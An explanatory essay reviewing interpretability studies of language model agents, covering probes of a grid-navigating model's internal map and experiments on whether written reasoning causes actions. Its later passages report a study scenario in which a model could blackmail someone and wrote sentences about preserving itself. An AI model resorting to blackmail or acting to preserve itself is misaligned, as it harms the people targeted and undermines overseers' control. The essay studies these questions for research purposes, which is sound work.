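In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square on a grid with walls. The model received the grid as text and chose one move at a time. It could write out its reasoning before each move.

The model made the best move 97% of the time on grids 7 squares wide and 79% on grids 15 squares wide. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model also fetched a key in every trial where a locked door blocked the way. In these tests, it looks like an agent pursuing the goal in its instructions.

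But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of trials. Of its suboptimal moves, 75% went towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. The results show that something other than the stated goal influences the model's moves, though they don't show whether the model contains anything like a goal of having the key.

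Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The best probe identified the contents of about 70% of the squares. On average, it placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it lost much of the detail about walls. This suggests that the model's mistakes might be sensible moves based on an imprecise internal map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one.

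That would be like the mouse that goes left because it wrongly expects the cheese there. However, some moves would fit the map by luck. In a maze with a single route, about one move in four is right on any map, and in grids like these the figure was only 37%. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one overall. The model must therefore have had information that the probe missed, so the blur may come partly from the probe.

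The researchers used another probe to decode the next ten moves at once. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the model had written its reasoning, and 66.5% afterwards. It got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time before the reasoning, and less often afterwards. Random guessing would get all five right 0.1% of the time, but a guesser who knew that routes often continue in a straight line would also beat that. The researchers think that reasoning shifts the model's activations from representing the map and the longer route towards representing the next step.

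None of this shows that the map or the plan causes the moves. The researchers patched in activations from grids where the agent or the goal stood somewhere else. Changing a single layer had no effect at the places where the probes had read the map. Patching worked only when they replaced every layer, and then only at the text describing the grid or just before the answer. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid's description is almost the same as showing it another grid. The map may still guide the moves in a form that is spread over many layers.

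### Whether written reasoning causes the action

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and the text often contains what looks like a plan. Researchers can read this plan without a probe and edit it directly, but they still need to find out whether the model acts on it.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a direct test using 396 pairs of decisions in which a model had chosen different actions. The researchers gave the model the situation from one decision, followed by part of its reasoning from the other, and made it choose an action. The model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that had originally followed that reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the action it had originally chosen in that situation.

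Written reasoning can therefore override the situation it is supposed to describe. But a borrowed passage contains facts as well as a plan, so it may have misled the model about where it was. Smaller changes had less effect. Inserting a neutral sentence changed the preferred action in 9.6% of cases. Inserting a sentence in favour of the action the model already preferred raised that action's probability from 0.76 to 0.99. The text also had less influence once the model strongly preferred one action.

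*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) separates the effect of the facts stated in an agent's reasoning from the effect of its conclusion. The agent handled files, some of them locked. After it wrote its reasoning, the researchers reversed the statements about whether a particular file was locked and left the rest unchanged. Calling a locked file unlocked made the command to move it more likely, but the effect was only about a quarter as large as that of swapping the whole reasoning. The edit had almost no effect when it called an unlocked file locked.

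One edited text listed a file called alpha.log as unlocked, but still said "don't touch" and still concluded that report.txt was the only unlocked file. The agent left alpha.log alone and went ahead with report.txt. It apparently followed the conclusion already in the text instead of working it out again from the altered facts. The edit came after the plan was complete, so it can't show how the agent arrived at the plan.

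Edits may also understate the effect of the reasoning text. *Thought Branches* (2025) compares sentences that researchers insert with sentences the model writes itself when they cut its text short and let it continue. In scenarios where the model could blackmail someone or report wrongdoing, inserted sentences had almost no effect on how often it did either. The model often ignored them or soon wrote something that overrode them. Its own sentences fitted the surrounding text better and changed its plan more often. A small effect from a clumsy edit is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning doesn't affect what the model does.

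A model's reasoning might affect what it does even if the decision is made elsewhere. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), researchers detected from a model's activations its decision to use an outside tool before that decision appeared in the text. They suppressed or inserted that signal and examined how the reasoning changed. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) reports that models represent their future behaviour separately, and that these representations make better targets for steering.

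As in Libet's experiment, the early signal could affect the action through the later stage. But in neural networks, researchers can change the later stage without changing the earlier one. The borrowed passages come close to doing this, and they had a large effect on the action.

A written plan is also easier to test than a written motive. In the blackmail scenario, the model sometimes wrote sentences about preserving itself. *Thought Branches* finds that these sentences had little causal effect, whether the researchers edited them or had the model write afresh. Like Davidson's Amelie, who had two reasons to go to Chicago but acted on only one, a model may state a reason that it doesn't act on. The sentences alone therefore aren't good evidence of a goal of self-preservation, though the finding doesn't rule out such a goal elsewhere, in the model's activations or in its reading of the scenario.
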